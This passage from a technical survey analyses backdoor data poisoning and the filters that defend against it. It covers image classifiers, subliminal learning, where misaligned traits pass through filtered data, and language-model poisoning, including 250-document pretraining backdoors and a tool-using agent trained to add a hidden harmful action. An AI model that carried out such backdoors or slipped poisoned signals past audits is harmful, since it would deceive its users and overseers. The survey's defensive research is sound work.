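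One remedy is to use a model trained for the domain. Another is to adapt a general model. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts a vision-language model to check a classifier's inputs while the classifier is in use, with the aim of keeping the check separate from the classifier's "corrupted parameters". When the task is to filter a training set, the most convenient data for adapting the extractor are the suspect data, a problem that their setting avoids.

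### Freezing the extractor or fine-tuning it

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained network on new data. If a defender fine-tunes CLIP on the airplane dataset with its labels, CLIP learns to tell birds from airplanes in tiny photographs, but it also learns to associate a grey pixel with the label "bird". Like the suspect model, it has now been trained on the poisoned data, though from a better starting point. The label check gets weaker with every epoch because CLIP learns to predict the attacker's labels.

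Training on the suspect data gives the defender a model that responds to the trigger. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025) deliberately uses this response. Its method, BYE, fine-tunes a multimodal language model on the suspect data and then examines the model's attention, the weights that determine which parts of the input it uses. In a poisoned example, the attention concentrates abnormally on the trigger. The tests used two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and put a small black square in the middle of 10% of the pictures, paired with a fixed output. A model will readily learn a link that strong, so these conditions suit a method that depends on the model learning the trigger. The tests are weaker evidence for how well BYE handles faint or rare triggers, where a defender would most want help.

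Poisoned examples may not stand out even after fine-tuning, as the overlapping features in ASSET's transfer tests suggest. Freezing layers doesn't necessarily protect the final model either, since Zhang and colleagues' patch attack worked even though only the last layers learned from the poisoned data. The frozen layers must have encoded the patch well enough for the last layers to use it.

As a middle option, a defender can train only a linear classifier on frozen features. The features stay independent of the suspect data, but the classifier still learns from the suspect labels, and it can learn the backdoor if the features encode the trigger. Fine-tuning on a trusted set avoids the attacker's labels if the set is clean.

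The defender can also check the labels with a frozen extractor before fine-tuning, then fine-tune only on the images that pass. This is safest against dirty-label poison, which the frozen check can remove before the network learns anything from it. Clean-label poison would pass the check, and the network would learn its trigger. The defender could then look for that trigger in the fine-tuned features, but this is the same task as filtering with a suspect model.

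## Poison that a clean extractor does not register

A frozen extractor can remove dirty-label poison before any training on the suspect data, but clean-label poison passes the label check. The extractor's features might still expose clean-label poison in another way, depending on how the trigger affects them.

Hou, Li and Yao (2024), in *DeDe*, describe an ideal case in which the trigger does nothing. Let $f_\theta$ be a clean encoder, $f_{\theta^*}$ the same encoder with a backdoor, $x$ an ordinary picture and $x^*$ the same picture with the trigger. Then

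$$f_{\theta^*}(x)=f_\theta(x)=e,\qquad f_{\theta^*}(x^*)=e^*,\qquad f_\theta(x^*)=e$$

Both encoders map the ordinary picture to $e$. The backdoored encoder maps the triggered picture to $e^*$, a vector the attacker chose, while the clean encoder still maps it to $e$. Hou and colleagues use this difference to find pictures that activate a backdoor in an encoder. But a defender who filters with the clean encoder gets $e$ for both pictures and can't tell from it which one has the trigger.

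Real extractors only approximate this. When Feng and colleagues stamped a trigger on random pictures, even a clean encoder gave those pictures slightly more similar vectors.

### Encoded and salient triggers

Suppose a trigger turns an image $x$ into $T(x)$, and an extractor $h$ computes the representations. The trigger is encoded if there are weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

$$w\cdot h(T(x))+b>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad w\cdot h(x)+b<0$$

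for nearly all images, say 95%, including images that nobody used to choose $w$ and $b$. Finding $w$ takes examples with known triggers, which a defender doesn't normally have.

A trigger is salient to a filter at a given poison rate if the filter can find the poison without such examples. A reasonable standard is that the filter flags at least 90% of the poison and at most 5% of the clean images. Whether a trigger is encoded depends on the extractor and the kind of image, and whether it is salient also depends on the filter and the poison rate.

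Suppose 250 of 5,000 bird images contain a trigger, and every image is labeled correctly. Along one direction of the feature space, images without the trigger vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the trigger shifts an image by 1. Along another direction, which reflects how large the bird is in the picture, they vary with a standard deviation of 3, and the trigger has no effect.

- A linear classifier that uses only the trigger's direction can put its threshold halfway, five standard deviations from each group. If both groups follow bell curves, it makes fewer than one mistake in a million images.
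- The spectral signature filter looks for the direction of greatest variation. The poison adds $0.05\times0.95\times1^2\approx0.05$ to the variance along the trigger's direction, for a total of about 0.06. The variance along the size direction is 9, so the filter deletes the largest and smallest birds.

The trigger would have to shift the birds by about 14 instead of 1 for its direction to have the largest variance. A filter that first evens out the ordinary variation, as SPECTRE does, has a much easier task. After rescaling, the variance is about 5.8 along the trigger's direction and 1 along the others. But if only five birds have the trigger, that figure drops to 1.1, even though the trigger is encoded just as strongly. With 5,000 images and 64 features, chance alone would give some direction a larger variance than that, so the trigger no longer stands out even with this filter.

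#### The same detectors on two sets of features

Pan and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet, froze every layer except the last, and trained that layer on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the whole dataset poisoned by a blended pattern. The attack succeeded 93.9% of the time. Since the last layer is linear, the frozen features must have encoded the pattern.

The spectral signature filter found only 11.6% of the poison in those features. By calculation, it flagged about 15,000 images, and choosing that many at random would have found 30%. In another experiment, Pan and colleagues used the same trigger and poison rate against a network trained from scratch. The table shows the share of the poison that each of five detectors found in both experiments.

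| Detector | Network trained from scratch on the poisoned data | Frozen ImageNet network with a new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 97.7% | 11.6% |
| SPECTRE | 99.7% | 68.5% |
| Activation clustering | 96.9% | 0.6% |
| Beatrix | 99.7% | 13.1% |
| ASSET | 99.9% | 99.2% |

The detectors that use the network's features unchanged did much worse on the frozen network, though SPECTRE did better than the other three, as the made-up example would suggest. ASSET did well on both, but it trains its own detector using trusted images.

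This is not a controlled comparison, because the two networks had different starting points and training. The amount of poison was also extreme. The 10,000 relabelled images made up most of the target class, and the class average was closer to them than to the clean images. But this affected both columns, so it can't explain the difference alone.

Dey and Islam ran a better-controlled comparison, changing only the network that supplied the features, and got the opposite result. DINOv2 performed far better than the suspect model. But the FLIP attack they studied changes only labels, so the training images contained no trigger that DINOv2 could have failed to detect. The better source of features therefore seems to depend on what the attacker changed.

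### When the gap disappears

The separation condition for spectral signatures requires a wide gap $\Delta$ between the mean representations of clean and poisoned images. Suppose the attacker marks 250 of the 5,000 real bird images, chosen at random, and the extractor discards the mark completely. The marked images then have the same representations as they would without the mark, so the expected difference between the two means is zero.

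Any remaining gap comes from the random choice of birds. With 64 features and a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, it would typically be no more than about $0.5\sigma$, while the condition requires about $11\sigma$. More poison normally makes the condition easier to meet, but a gap of zero is too small at any poison rate.

The two groups of representations follow the same distribution, so the best possible detector in Pan and colleagues' classical bound has an error rate of one half, the same as a coin toss. No statistic computed from those features can do better, however the defender rescales or clusters them. Failing the condition would not by itself rule out detection.

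An attacker who chose unusual birds would leave some trace, because that choice would shift the mean. Some clean-label attacks also alter the rest of the image, and an extractor might register that change even if it did not register the trigger.

With dirty-label poison, the gap remains. A clean extractor still gives a marked airplane labelled "bird" the vector of an airplane, so the gap is the ordinary distance between airplanes and birds.

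### Four cases

The table below is an original analysis that follows from the definitions above. It assumes that the extractor is clean and was trained on similar pictures, and that most labels are correct.

| Label | Trigger | Example | Check of the label against the picture | Search for unusual features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Encoded | Airplane labelled "bird", with a visible pattern | Usually works | Works if the trigger is salient, or if airplanes stand out among birds |
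| Wrong | Not encoded, or no trigger in the image | Airplane labelled "bird", with a pixel that the extractor ignores | Works | Works only if airplanes stand out among birds |
| Right | Encoded | Bird with a visible pattern | Fails | Works if the trigger is salient |
| Right | Not encoded | Bird with a pixel that the extractor ignores | Fails | Fails |

The first row includes "usually" because a label check that compares neighbours can fail when the trigger is very conspicuous. If all 250 marked airplanes lie close together, the 20 nearest neighbours of each are other marked airplanes, all labelled "bird", so the vote supports the wrong label. A search for dense clusters should then find the marked airplanes, as it might with a backdoored extractor.

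The last row describes poison that a filter cannot detect from the extractor's features alone. Other filters may still find it, since a model trained on the poisoned data may learn the trigger and thereby reveal the poison.

#### How the cases compare with published results

Attacks that change only labels are a good test of the second row. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the CLIP-guided defence stopped two such attacks, FLIP and GCB, while ABL had no effect on either. A defence that looks for abnormal neurons in the suspect model did hardly better, with attack success of 98.5% and 99.9%. Because the training images contain no trigger, the suspect model has no unusual response for a defence to detect, but the labels still don't match the images.

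A related test in the same paper used pictures that mixed features of two classes and carried the label of a third. CLIP can confuse the two classes in the picture, but neither is the target, so the label still looks wrong. The defence cut the attack's success rate from 85.0% to 0.3% in one version and from 77.7% to 1.2% in the other.

The label check's failure on the house-number images of SVHN falls outside the table's assumption that the extractor is familiar with the pictures.

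Clean-label attacks should defeat any label check. In Xu and colleagues' tests, they mostly survived decoupled training, but not ABL, because the suspect model had learned the triggers quickly. These results agree with the table on the label check, but they can't distinguish its two right-label rows, since ABL's success doesn't show whether CLIP encoded the triggers. A direct test would train a linear classifier on CLIP's features to tell marked from unmarked copies of the same pictures.

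Transfer tests by Pan and colleagues give some evidence for the third row. They poisoned 5% of the dataset with a clean-label attack designed for pretrained networks and again trained only the last layer. Without a filter, the attack succeeded 56.4% of the time, so the frozen features encoded the trigger at least partly. The spectral signature filter found 53.6% of the poison and Beatrix found 89.6%. After filtering with Beatrix, the attack succeeded only 5.5% of the time. Most of this clean-label poison could therefore be detected using features from a network that had never been trained on the suspect data.

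Narcissus is harder to place. The older detectors missed nearly all of its images, even with features from a network trained on those images. Pan and colleagues explain that its trigger is strongly entangled with the features that normally identify the target class. A clean extractor might well encode such a trigger, but as a feature that makes a bird look more like a bird. The poisoned image would then look neither mislabeled nor like an outlier, and the defender would be no better off in the third row than in the fourth.

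### When the blind spot does harm

A poisoned image that the extractor doesn't register is dangerous only if some later model learns from it. Whether one can depends on how the defender trains the final model. The case for harmlessness has two premises:

1. The extractor gives a triggered picture the same vector as the original, so $h(T(x))=h(x)$.
2. The final model is a classifier $g$ that takes only this vector as its input, and the extractor stays frozen while $g$ trains.

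So $g(h(T(x)))=g(h(x))$ for every picture, and the trigger cannot change the answer, whatever labels the attacker supplied and however complicated $g$ is. Wrong labels can still make $g$ less accurate, but they can't create a backdoor that responds to this trigger.

If the extractor does not remove the trigger completely, the argument weakens gradually. Suppose the trigger moves a picture's vector by at most $\eta$. A linear classifier can then classify the original and triggered pictures differently only if the original lies within $\eta$ of the boundary between two classes. To make the trigger work on most airplanes, training would have to place the boundary between nearly every airplane and its triggered copy. This is possible only if the trigger moves airplanes farther in some direction than the airplanes differ from one another in that direction.

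A linear classifier on frozen features can learn a reliable backdoor only from a trigger that those features encode. A defender who filters and classifies with the same frozen extractor should worry most about triggers that are encoded but not salient, like the blended pattern in the frozen ImageNet network. If the extractor drops a trigger, the poison will get through the filter, but the classifier will have little to learn from it.

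Hou and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. They trained simple classifiers on top of several encoders, once with clean data and once with 1% of the images poisoned:

| Encoder | Attack success, clean training data | Attack success, 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10.2% | 18.8% |
| BadEncoder backdoor | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| CTRL backdoor | 63.8% | 95.4% |
| DRUPE backdoor | 96.3% | 100.0% |
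| CLIP backdoor | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| BadCLIP backdoor | 11.7% | 98.3% |

With the clean encoder, the poison raised attack success by only 8.6 points. The small rise suggests that the encoder didn't drop the trigger completely. The BadCLIP encoder is the most informative comparison because it was almost as harmless as the clean encoder when the training data was clean, but with the same 1% of poison, the attack succeeded almost every time. This encoder probably represented the trigger distinctly but not as the target class, and the poisoned labels then linked the two.

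The assumption that the extractor drops the trigger often fails for visible triggers. The frozen ImageNet network passed on enough of the blended pattern for the attack to succeed 93.9% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues' patch also got through frozen layers. These experiments poisoned 20% of the whole dataset and 20% of the target class, so they don't show that a few hundred images would be enough.

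#### Training a new network on the filtered data

The other premise fails when the defender uses the extractor only as a filter and then trains a new network from scratch, as in the usual train-filter-retrain cycle. The new network is trained on the pixels, which still contain the trigger. If the poison is clean-label and the extractor drops its trigger, the filter removes no more poison than chance would, and the new network learns from the poison that remains. Without a defence, all of Xu and colleagues' clean-label attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

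Fine-tuning every layer of a pretrained network falls between these two situations, because it starts from features that may drop the trigger but can change them. In Pan and colleagues' tests, two attacks succeeded 97.5% and 98.7% of the time when every layer could change. The blended trigger, however, worked when only the last layer could change but did not reach a high success rate when every layer could. Training more layers on the poisoned data therefore doesn't always make a trigger more effective, and a defender would have to test the particular procedure.

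The argument for harmlessness also has exceptions that are easy to overlook in practice:

- The filter and the final classifier may use different layers of the same extractor. A trigger that has vanished from the last layer may still be present in an earlier one.
- The defender may freeze the extractor now and fine-tune it on the same data a year later. Poison that did nothing at first could then take effect.
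- Somebody else may train on the filtered dataset. A defender who publishes the data can't know which network that person will use.
- If the extractor has a backdoor, the trigger may change its vectors sharply, and the classifier can use that change.

Some poison that escapes a filter is too weak to affect any model. When Xu and colleagues randomly hid or faded parts of a clean-label trigger, the poisoned images that passed their filter contained little of the trigger, and attack success after the defence was at most 2.4%. In that test, the filter used the suspect model to detect clean-label poison, so an image whose trigger was too faint to detect also taught the model little. An external extractor does not provide this assurance, because it and the new network can respond to quite different things.

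### A signal that related models pick up

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported a more surprising case of data that affect one model and look harmless to others. They found it in language models and called it subliminal learning. It need not involve an attacker or a trigger, but it raises the same question of whether a filter can detect something that only certain models learn.

Researchers took a language model with a particular trait, such as a fondness for owls, and used this teacher to generate data with no apparent connection to the trait, such as sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait, then trained a second model, the student, on the remaining data. According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), students trained on numbers from an owl-loving teacher chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often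 than before training. The effect also occurred with misaligned teachers, which had learned broadly harmful behaviour, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with negative associations.

The transfer worked when the teacher and the student came from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues support this with a theorem. According to *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026), if the two models start from the same weights, a small training step on any teacher output, regardless of its content, moves the student's weights either toward the teacher's or at right angles to that direction. The theorem doesn't determine how far the student will move, so it doesn't predict how strong the trait will become.

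This reasoning does not apply to a network with different starting weights, so such a network need not move toward the teacher. A defender who judged the number sequences with an unrelated model might therefore miss the signal in them, much as a defender would miss a grey pixel when using an extractor that ignores it.

#### Attempts to detect it

Inspecting the content of the data has not worked well. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that a standard audit of the input data would not catch the hidden signal.

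Gisler and colleagues controlled the content even more strictly. They had a teacher that loved a particular animal paraphrase a set of fixed sentences, then discarded every paraphrase that a judge model rated 0.95 or lower for faithfulness or that contained words associated with the animal. A second judge rejected only about 2% of what remained. Students trained on these paraphrases still preferred dolphins 19.1 points more often, and eagles 11.1 points more often, than students trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. For three other animals, the effects were small or not statistically significant.

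Even paraphrases of sentences that criticised the animal passed on the preference, with gains of 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. The experiment used a single small model as both teacher and student and tested only animal preferences, so it is not direct evidence about more dangerous traits.

Other researchers have looked for the signal in how the data changes a model. Hadley and Gultepe found that training on such data produces updates that correlate with the vector they had added to the teacher to create the trait. They think this shows promise for auditing data, but a defender who doesn't know the trait wouldn't have that vector to compare with.

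Madl tested a similar idea in a small image network, using the teacher's weights. Before training the students, he compared the direction of each one's first update with the direction the teacher had moved in while learning its task. This predicted which students would pick up the teacher's ability, with an AUROC of 0.997. In language models, however, the same check gave no reliable warning. A student picked up a tendency to agree with users' false statements at about 63% of its strength in the teacher, and none of the four audits he tried detected it.

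Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, propose a way to find a trait without knowing what it is. It needs several datasets from the same teacher on different tasks. The defender trains the same base model separately on each, and records the change in weights $\Delta_j$ that dataset $j$ causes. If the teacher leaves its trait in everything it generates, the trait should appear in every $\Delta_j$ to about the same degree, whereas the skills the datasets teach should vary. For a direction $v$ in the space of weights, with $c_j(v)=\Delta_j\cdot v$, the method compares the variance of these numbers across datasets with the square of their mean:

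$$\rho(v)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\bar c(v)^2}$$

The method looks for a direction in which $\rho$ is small, meaning that variation along it is smallest relative to the average. The spectral signature filter instead searches a class for the direction of greatest variation. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the method recovered animal preferences that had not been specified in advance, and removing the direction it found suppressed them with little loss in task performance. Egan and colleagues point out that the method always returns some direction, whether or not there is a trait, so the defender has to strengthen that direction in the model and watch how the behaviour changes. Another limitation is that the tests used traits the researchers had planted themselves.

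#### How robust the effect is

Subliminal learning may be less of a threat than the early results suggested. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a model's weights instead of the weights themselves. The effect was strongest when the addition was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

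The effect also depended on the instructions placed before each conversation. In one experiment, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the instructions were the same in training and testing, and in 12.9% when testing used no instructions. The original model mentioned them in 8.9%. Nief and colleagues call the effect fragile, but they worked with open models and can't say how companies that offer fine-tuning as a service carry it out.

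A shared starting point is also not always necessary. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between different models when the questions behind the data cover a broad range of subjects. In Madl's tests with language models, a preference for a name didn't depend on the starting weights, because it spread through similarities between words that different models share. Even after he excluded the name from training, the student's probability of producing it rose to 0.40 on average. A filter based on an unrelated model might have a better chance of catching this kind of transfer, but Madl found it after training, by looking for words whose probability had risen in the student.

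## What the cycle costs and how it scales

The source of the features also decides how much computing a filter needs. The train-filter-retrain cycle costs

$$C = T_{\text{detector}} + F + T_{\text{final}}$$

where $T_{\text{detector}}$ is the cost of training the network that supplies the features, $F$ is the cost of one feature pass (running every example through that network once), and $T_{\text{final}}$ is the cost of training the model that the defender will deploy. Computing scores from stored features usually adds little, although a nearest-neighbour search over a very large dataset can be slow.

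How much $F$ matters depends on how long training lasts. A training step runs an example forward through the network and then backward to compute the weight changes, and the backward part takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward part. A feature pass needs only the forward part, so it takes about $1/(3E)$ of the computation needed to train for $E$ epochs. That is 0.3% for an image classifier trained for 100 epochs. Language-model pretraining usually goes through its corpus only about once, so a feature pass with a model of the same size takes about a third of the training computation.

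The table gives the total in units of $T$, one training run of the final model, for a detector with the same architecture as the final model.

| Source of features | Total cost | Image classifier, 100 epochs | Language model, one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | $2T+F$ | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Suspect model, three rounds of filtering | $4T+3F$ | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Label-free network | $T_{\text{label-free}}+F+T$ | about 3 | 2.3 |
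| External extractor | $F+T$ | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The label-free figure for images assumes SimCLR with the same number of epochs, which takes about twice as much compute as ordinary training because every step uses two copies of each image. For text, the label-free row equals the suspect-model row because pretraining text has no class labels. The external extractor appears to need little compute because someone else trained it. A defender who trains one, as Han and colleagues did on CIFAR-100, has to do so only once and can reuse it on later datasets.

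Repeated filtering takes less computing than the table suggests when each round trains on a smaller set. If all six rounds of confusion training ran for the same number of epochs, their ordinary training would add up to 1.77 trainings on the full dataset, plus the confusion steps. HARVEY, the method in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, runs 20 rounds after its initial 20 epochs, but never trains on more than half of the data in a round. The whole procedure works out to at most about 150 epochs' worth of computing.

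### Published running times

The most useful published timings come from Huang and colleagues, who trained one CLIP model on CC3M in about 100 hours on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. Their local-density scan took 15 minutes on four A100s, or one A100-hour. A full cycle of training, scanning and retraining therefore takes about 201 A100-hours, nearly all of it for the two trainings. Their claim that a defender can clean CC3M in 15 minutes applies only to a defender who already has a CLIP model trained on the data. The 15 minutes probably include extracting the representations, because their procedure begins with that step.

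On the same hardware, ABL took 4.1 hours and Cognitive Distillation took 11.2 hours, because it solves a separate optimisation problem for every picture. If all four processors were busy throughout, Cognitive Distillation used about 45 A100-hours, almost half the compute of a training run. That estimate may be too high, because Huang and colleagues allow 16 processor-hours for all the detection methods on one model, which matches the sum of the three clock times without multiplying by four.

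For the larger CC12M dataset, Huang and colleagues report 400 processor-hours for each training run and 64 for detection, both four times the CC3M figures.

Zeng and colleagues say that META-SIFT is orders of magnitude faster than the automatic selection methods they compared it with. One reason is that it never trains a network to convergence. Each of its five repetitions goes through the data twice, and the trial updates make the second pass take perhaps three times as much computation as an ordinary one. The total is about 20 epochs of ordinary training, or a fifth of a 100-epoch run. The largest differences in speed probably come from work that some rival methods do after training, such as reconstructing a typical image of every class. The defender still has to run a filter and do the final training.

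### Stopping the detector early

The detector needs the suspect model's features to expose the poison, but the suspect model can otherwise be inaccurate. If ten epochs are enough to learn those features and the final model trains for 100, the cycle takes the compute of 1.1 full training runs, instead of 2.0 if both models train for 100 epochs.

*CSC* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that poisoned images form isolated clusters in the feature space early in training. The method groups features from early epochs with DBSCAN, which joins points that have many close neighbours and leaves out isolated points. It then identifies abnormal clusters by their density and mix of classes. The paper reports an average attack success rate near zero across four datasets and twelve attacks.

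But for some filters, the best evidence comes late in training. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces Telltale, which records every example's loss throughout training, converts each record into frequencies, and clusters the results. Clean and poisoned examples differ more after the model has converged, so Telltale discards the earlier part of each record. A defender who stopped training after ten epochs would not have the part it uses. Telltale caught at least 95.52% of the poison in every test and flagged at most 0.61% of the clean examples, without a trusted set.

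The two results are compatible because one concerns where the images lie in the feature space and the other concerns how their losses change. But they mean that a safe stopping point for one filter may be useless for another. Early stopping is also riskier when the training data contains little poison.

### Filtering during training

A defender can use one network as both detector and final model by filtering partway through its training. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DIFT*, do this for contrastive learning, the kind of label-free training that SimCLR uses. After each epoch, their method looks for poison in three steps:

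1. Find the images in the densest parts of the feature space, measured by the distance to each image's $k$-th nearest neighbour.
2. Compare these candidates with ten trusted images per class, and keep the ones that are far from every class.
3. Keep only the images that earlier epochs also flagged.

When the flagged set stops changing, the method also flags images with very similar features. It briefly fine-tunes the network on the flagged images to push their features apart, which breaks up the cluster the trigger created. Training then continues on the other images for the remaining epochs.

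DIFT looks for dense regions, where Huang and colleagues look for sparse ones, because it searches the whole dataset instead of small random batches.

When the CTRL attack poisoned 1% of the whole dataset, DIFT cut attack success on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR from 99.0% to 2.0%, and accuracy fell from 87.4% to 87.0%. Across nine combinations of dataset and training method, attack success with DIFT was at most 5.3%. Training a network, filtering the data with DBSCAN and then retraining left attack success between 37.1% and 74.7%. The DBSCAN filter probably just missed too much poison, although Zhu, Jin and colleagues call retraining ineffective. Retraining on the data that DIFT had filtered might have worked as well as DIFT, but it would have taken more computation.

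The main risk of filtering partway through training is that the network has already learned the backdoor. When Zhu, Jin and colleagues left out the fine-tuning step on CIFAR-10, attack success stayed at 86.4%, even though the network trained on filtered data for its remaining epochs. Their plot of the flagged set settling covers epochs 100 to 140, by which point many image classifiers would have finished training. Their theoretical argument for why poison forms dense clusters gets weaker as the poison rate falls, and they tested only a 1% rate.

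### Training a smaller stand-in

Another way to reduce computing is to train a small network as the detector. If it uses a tenth of the final model's computing per example, the whole cycle takes about as much computing as 1.1 trainings of the final model. But the small network may fail to learn poison that the final model learns, as with VGG and the ResNet in Tran and colleagues' tests.

In Huang and colleagues' tests, most attacks succeeded more often on the ResNet-50 they recommend for filtering than on the ViT-B/16 transformer. At the same poison rates, a clean-label attack succeeded 95.0% of the time on the ResNet-50 and 19.0% on the transformer, and an attack that slightly warps the image succeeded 83.8% and 12.2% of the time. It is safer to filter with a model that is more susceptible to the attacks than the final model is.

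Two triggers instead succeeded less often on the ResNet-50 than on the transformer. The success rates were 75.9% and 95.8% for a blended picture, and 67.3% and 82.9% for a periodic pattern. The ResNet-50's features still gave an AUROC above 0.996 for both triggers, so partial absorption was enough for detection. These figures cover only one pair of architectures, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't repeat the comparison for their own pair.

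### Unlearning the flagged examples

A defender can also keep the suspect model and make it forget the flagged examples, usually by raising its loss on them for a few epochs. This short repair replaces the final training, so the whole process takes little more compute than training once. Shi and colleagues avoid raising the loss because they say doing so lowers accuracy. They relabel the flagged images as an extra class that has no real members and fine-tune only the classifier, so that the model assigns images with the trigger to that class instead of the attacker's.

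Repairing a model can damage it even if it has no backdoor. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) tested eight repair methods on CIFAR-10 networks trained with at most ten poisoned images. Each of these "twins" had the same training recipe and random seed as a poisoned network, and the study kept a twin only if the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time. With a simple patch attack as the reference, seven methods lowered the twins' accuracy, by between 0.13 points (fine-tuning) and 5.70 points (I-BAU). The eighth, ABL, unlearns the images that the network learned fastest, and it ruined 41 of 50 twins in a wider set of tests. In a clean network the fastest-learned images are ordinary ones, so ABL was probably unlearning the normal task.

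Mistakenly filtering out clean data and then retraining does much less harm than mistakenly unlearning it, since the new network only loses some training data. Unlearning is therefore a poor choice when the defender isn't sure that the data contain poison.

The same experiments cast doubt on published claims that repair doesn't reduce accuracy. In BackdoorBench, a widely used test suite, three of the sixteen attacks come with a training schedule whose learning rate never falls. This leaves the networks less accurate than they should be, so fine-tuning them afterwards looks like an improvement. When Xu, Xu and Zhu changed only that schedule for one of these attacks, repair went from raising the twins' accuracy by 1.84 points to lowering it by 0.78. The loss also depends on how much clean data the defender has. Fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28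 points with all of it.

### Language models: a fixed number of documents

For a large language model, a second pretraining run and a feature pass are both serious expenses. In the cases tested so far, the amount of poison needed for an attack doesn't grow with the corpus.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each on about 20 tokens (word pieces) of text per parameter, the amount usually considered best for its size. Some of the training documents linked a trigger phrase to gibberish. They trained 72 models in total, using three random seeds for every setting and also testing smaller and larger corpora for the two smallest sizes.

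The attack's success was measured by perplexity, a score for how improbable a text is, and an increase above 50 after the trigger counted as a clear sign of gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack didn't work. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

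The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Continued clean training slowly weakened a similar backdoor. They studied only simple behaviours.

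In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found that the number of poisoned examples also matters more than their share of the data for a more complex behaviour. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model that uses software tools, with poisoned examples that taught it to add a hidden harmful action. In 161 runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No backdoor was installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these were almost half of the data, and installation became common from about 1,000. But the clean data varied only from 795 to 3,181 examples, so these results are much weaker evidence about large corpora than the pretraining experiments are.

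Near the boundary, whether the backdoor took hold depended on the random seed, and the training loss did not show whether it had. In one of their settings, four runs ended with losses within 0.007 of each other, but the attack success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A detector could therefore fail to learn a backdoor by chance while the final model learned it from the same data, and the defender would not be able to tell from the detector's loss.

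#### How much a filter has to catch

If a backdoor needs more than $n^*$ poisoned examples and the attacker has supplied $n$, the filter must catch at least a fraction $1-n^*/n$ of them. With 250 documents and $n^*=100$, that is 60%. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies a case with far more poison, 0.1% of all tokens. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, and the filter would have to catch more than 99.9% of them to leave fewer than 100. The paper likewise concludes that filters need near-perfect recall, and reports that its backdoors survived otherwise clean later training. The threshold for those more complex behaviours may be higher than 100, which would make the filter's task easier.

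#### A stand-in for a language model

Using a small language model as the detector would take much less compute. Compute per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so training a 600-million-parameter model on the whole 260-billion-token corpus would take about 1/22 as much as training the 13-billion-parameter model. Including a feature pass, the filter would add about 6% to the compute for the final training.

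The stand-in would have to be trained on the entire corpus of 260 billion tokens. A model of its size is usually trained on 12 billion tokens, and a random sample that large would contain only about 12 of the 250 poisoned documents, too few to install the backdoor. Nobody knows whether all 250 would install it in a model this small when they are spread across 260 billion tokens, because Souly and colleagues trained their smallest models on at most twice the usual amount.

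Their results suggest that small and large models absorb simple backdoors about equally well, but in the agentic case the same 0.1% share of poisoned data became more effective as the models grew. A small model used in place of a large one might then miss the behaviour that the large model learns.

### The gap at pretraining scale

The number of poisoned documents that an attacker needs stays roughly constant, but the separation condition for spectral signatures gets harder to meet as the corpus grows. With $n$ poisoned examples among $N$, the condition becomes

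$$\lVert\Delta\rVert \ \ge\ \sigma\sqrt{\frac{6N}{n}}$$

The table shows this guaranteed gap for $n=250$. It also shows the gap above which the data vary most along the direction of the poison, assuming clean examples vary by $\sigma$ in their widest direction and very little along the direction of the poison. This second gap is about $\sigma\sqrt{N/n}$, and a filter that scores examples only along the direction of greatest variation can't work below it.

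| Data containing 250 poisoned examples | Poison rate in the group | Gap that guarantees separation | Gap at which poison becomes the widest direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bird class, 5,250 images | 4.8% | 11σ | 5σ |
| 100,000 fine-tuning examples | 0.25% | 49σ | 20σ |
| 1 million documents | 0.025% | 155σ | 63σ |
| 100 million documents | 0.00025% | 1,550σ | 630σ |

These gaps are enormous. Many language models use representations of 4,096 numbers, and if no direction has a standard deviation above $\sigma$, a typical clean document is at most about $\sqrt{4096}\,\sigma=64\sigma$ from the average. The condition requires the poison to be more than twice that far away at a million documents, and 24 times as far at a hundred million. Poison at that distance would be obvious without any spectral analysis. The guarantee is therefore not useful at this scale, and the gap in the airplane experiment,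 roughly estimated at $4\sigma$, is far too small to meet the condition.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

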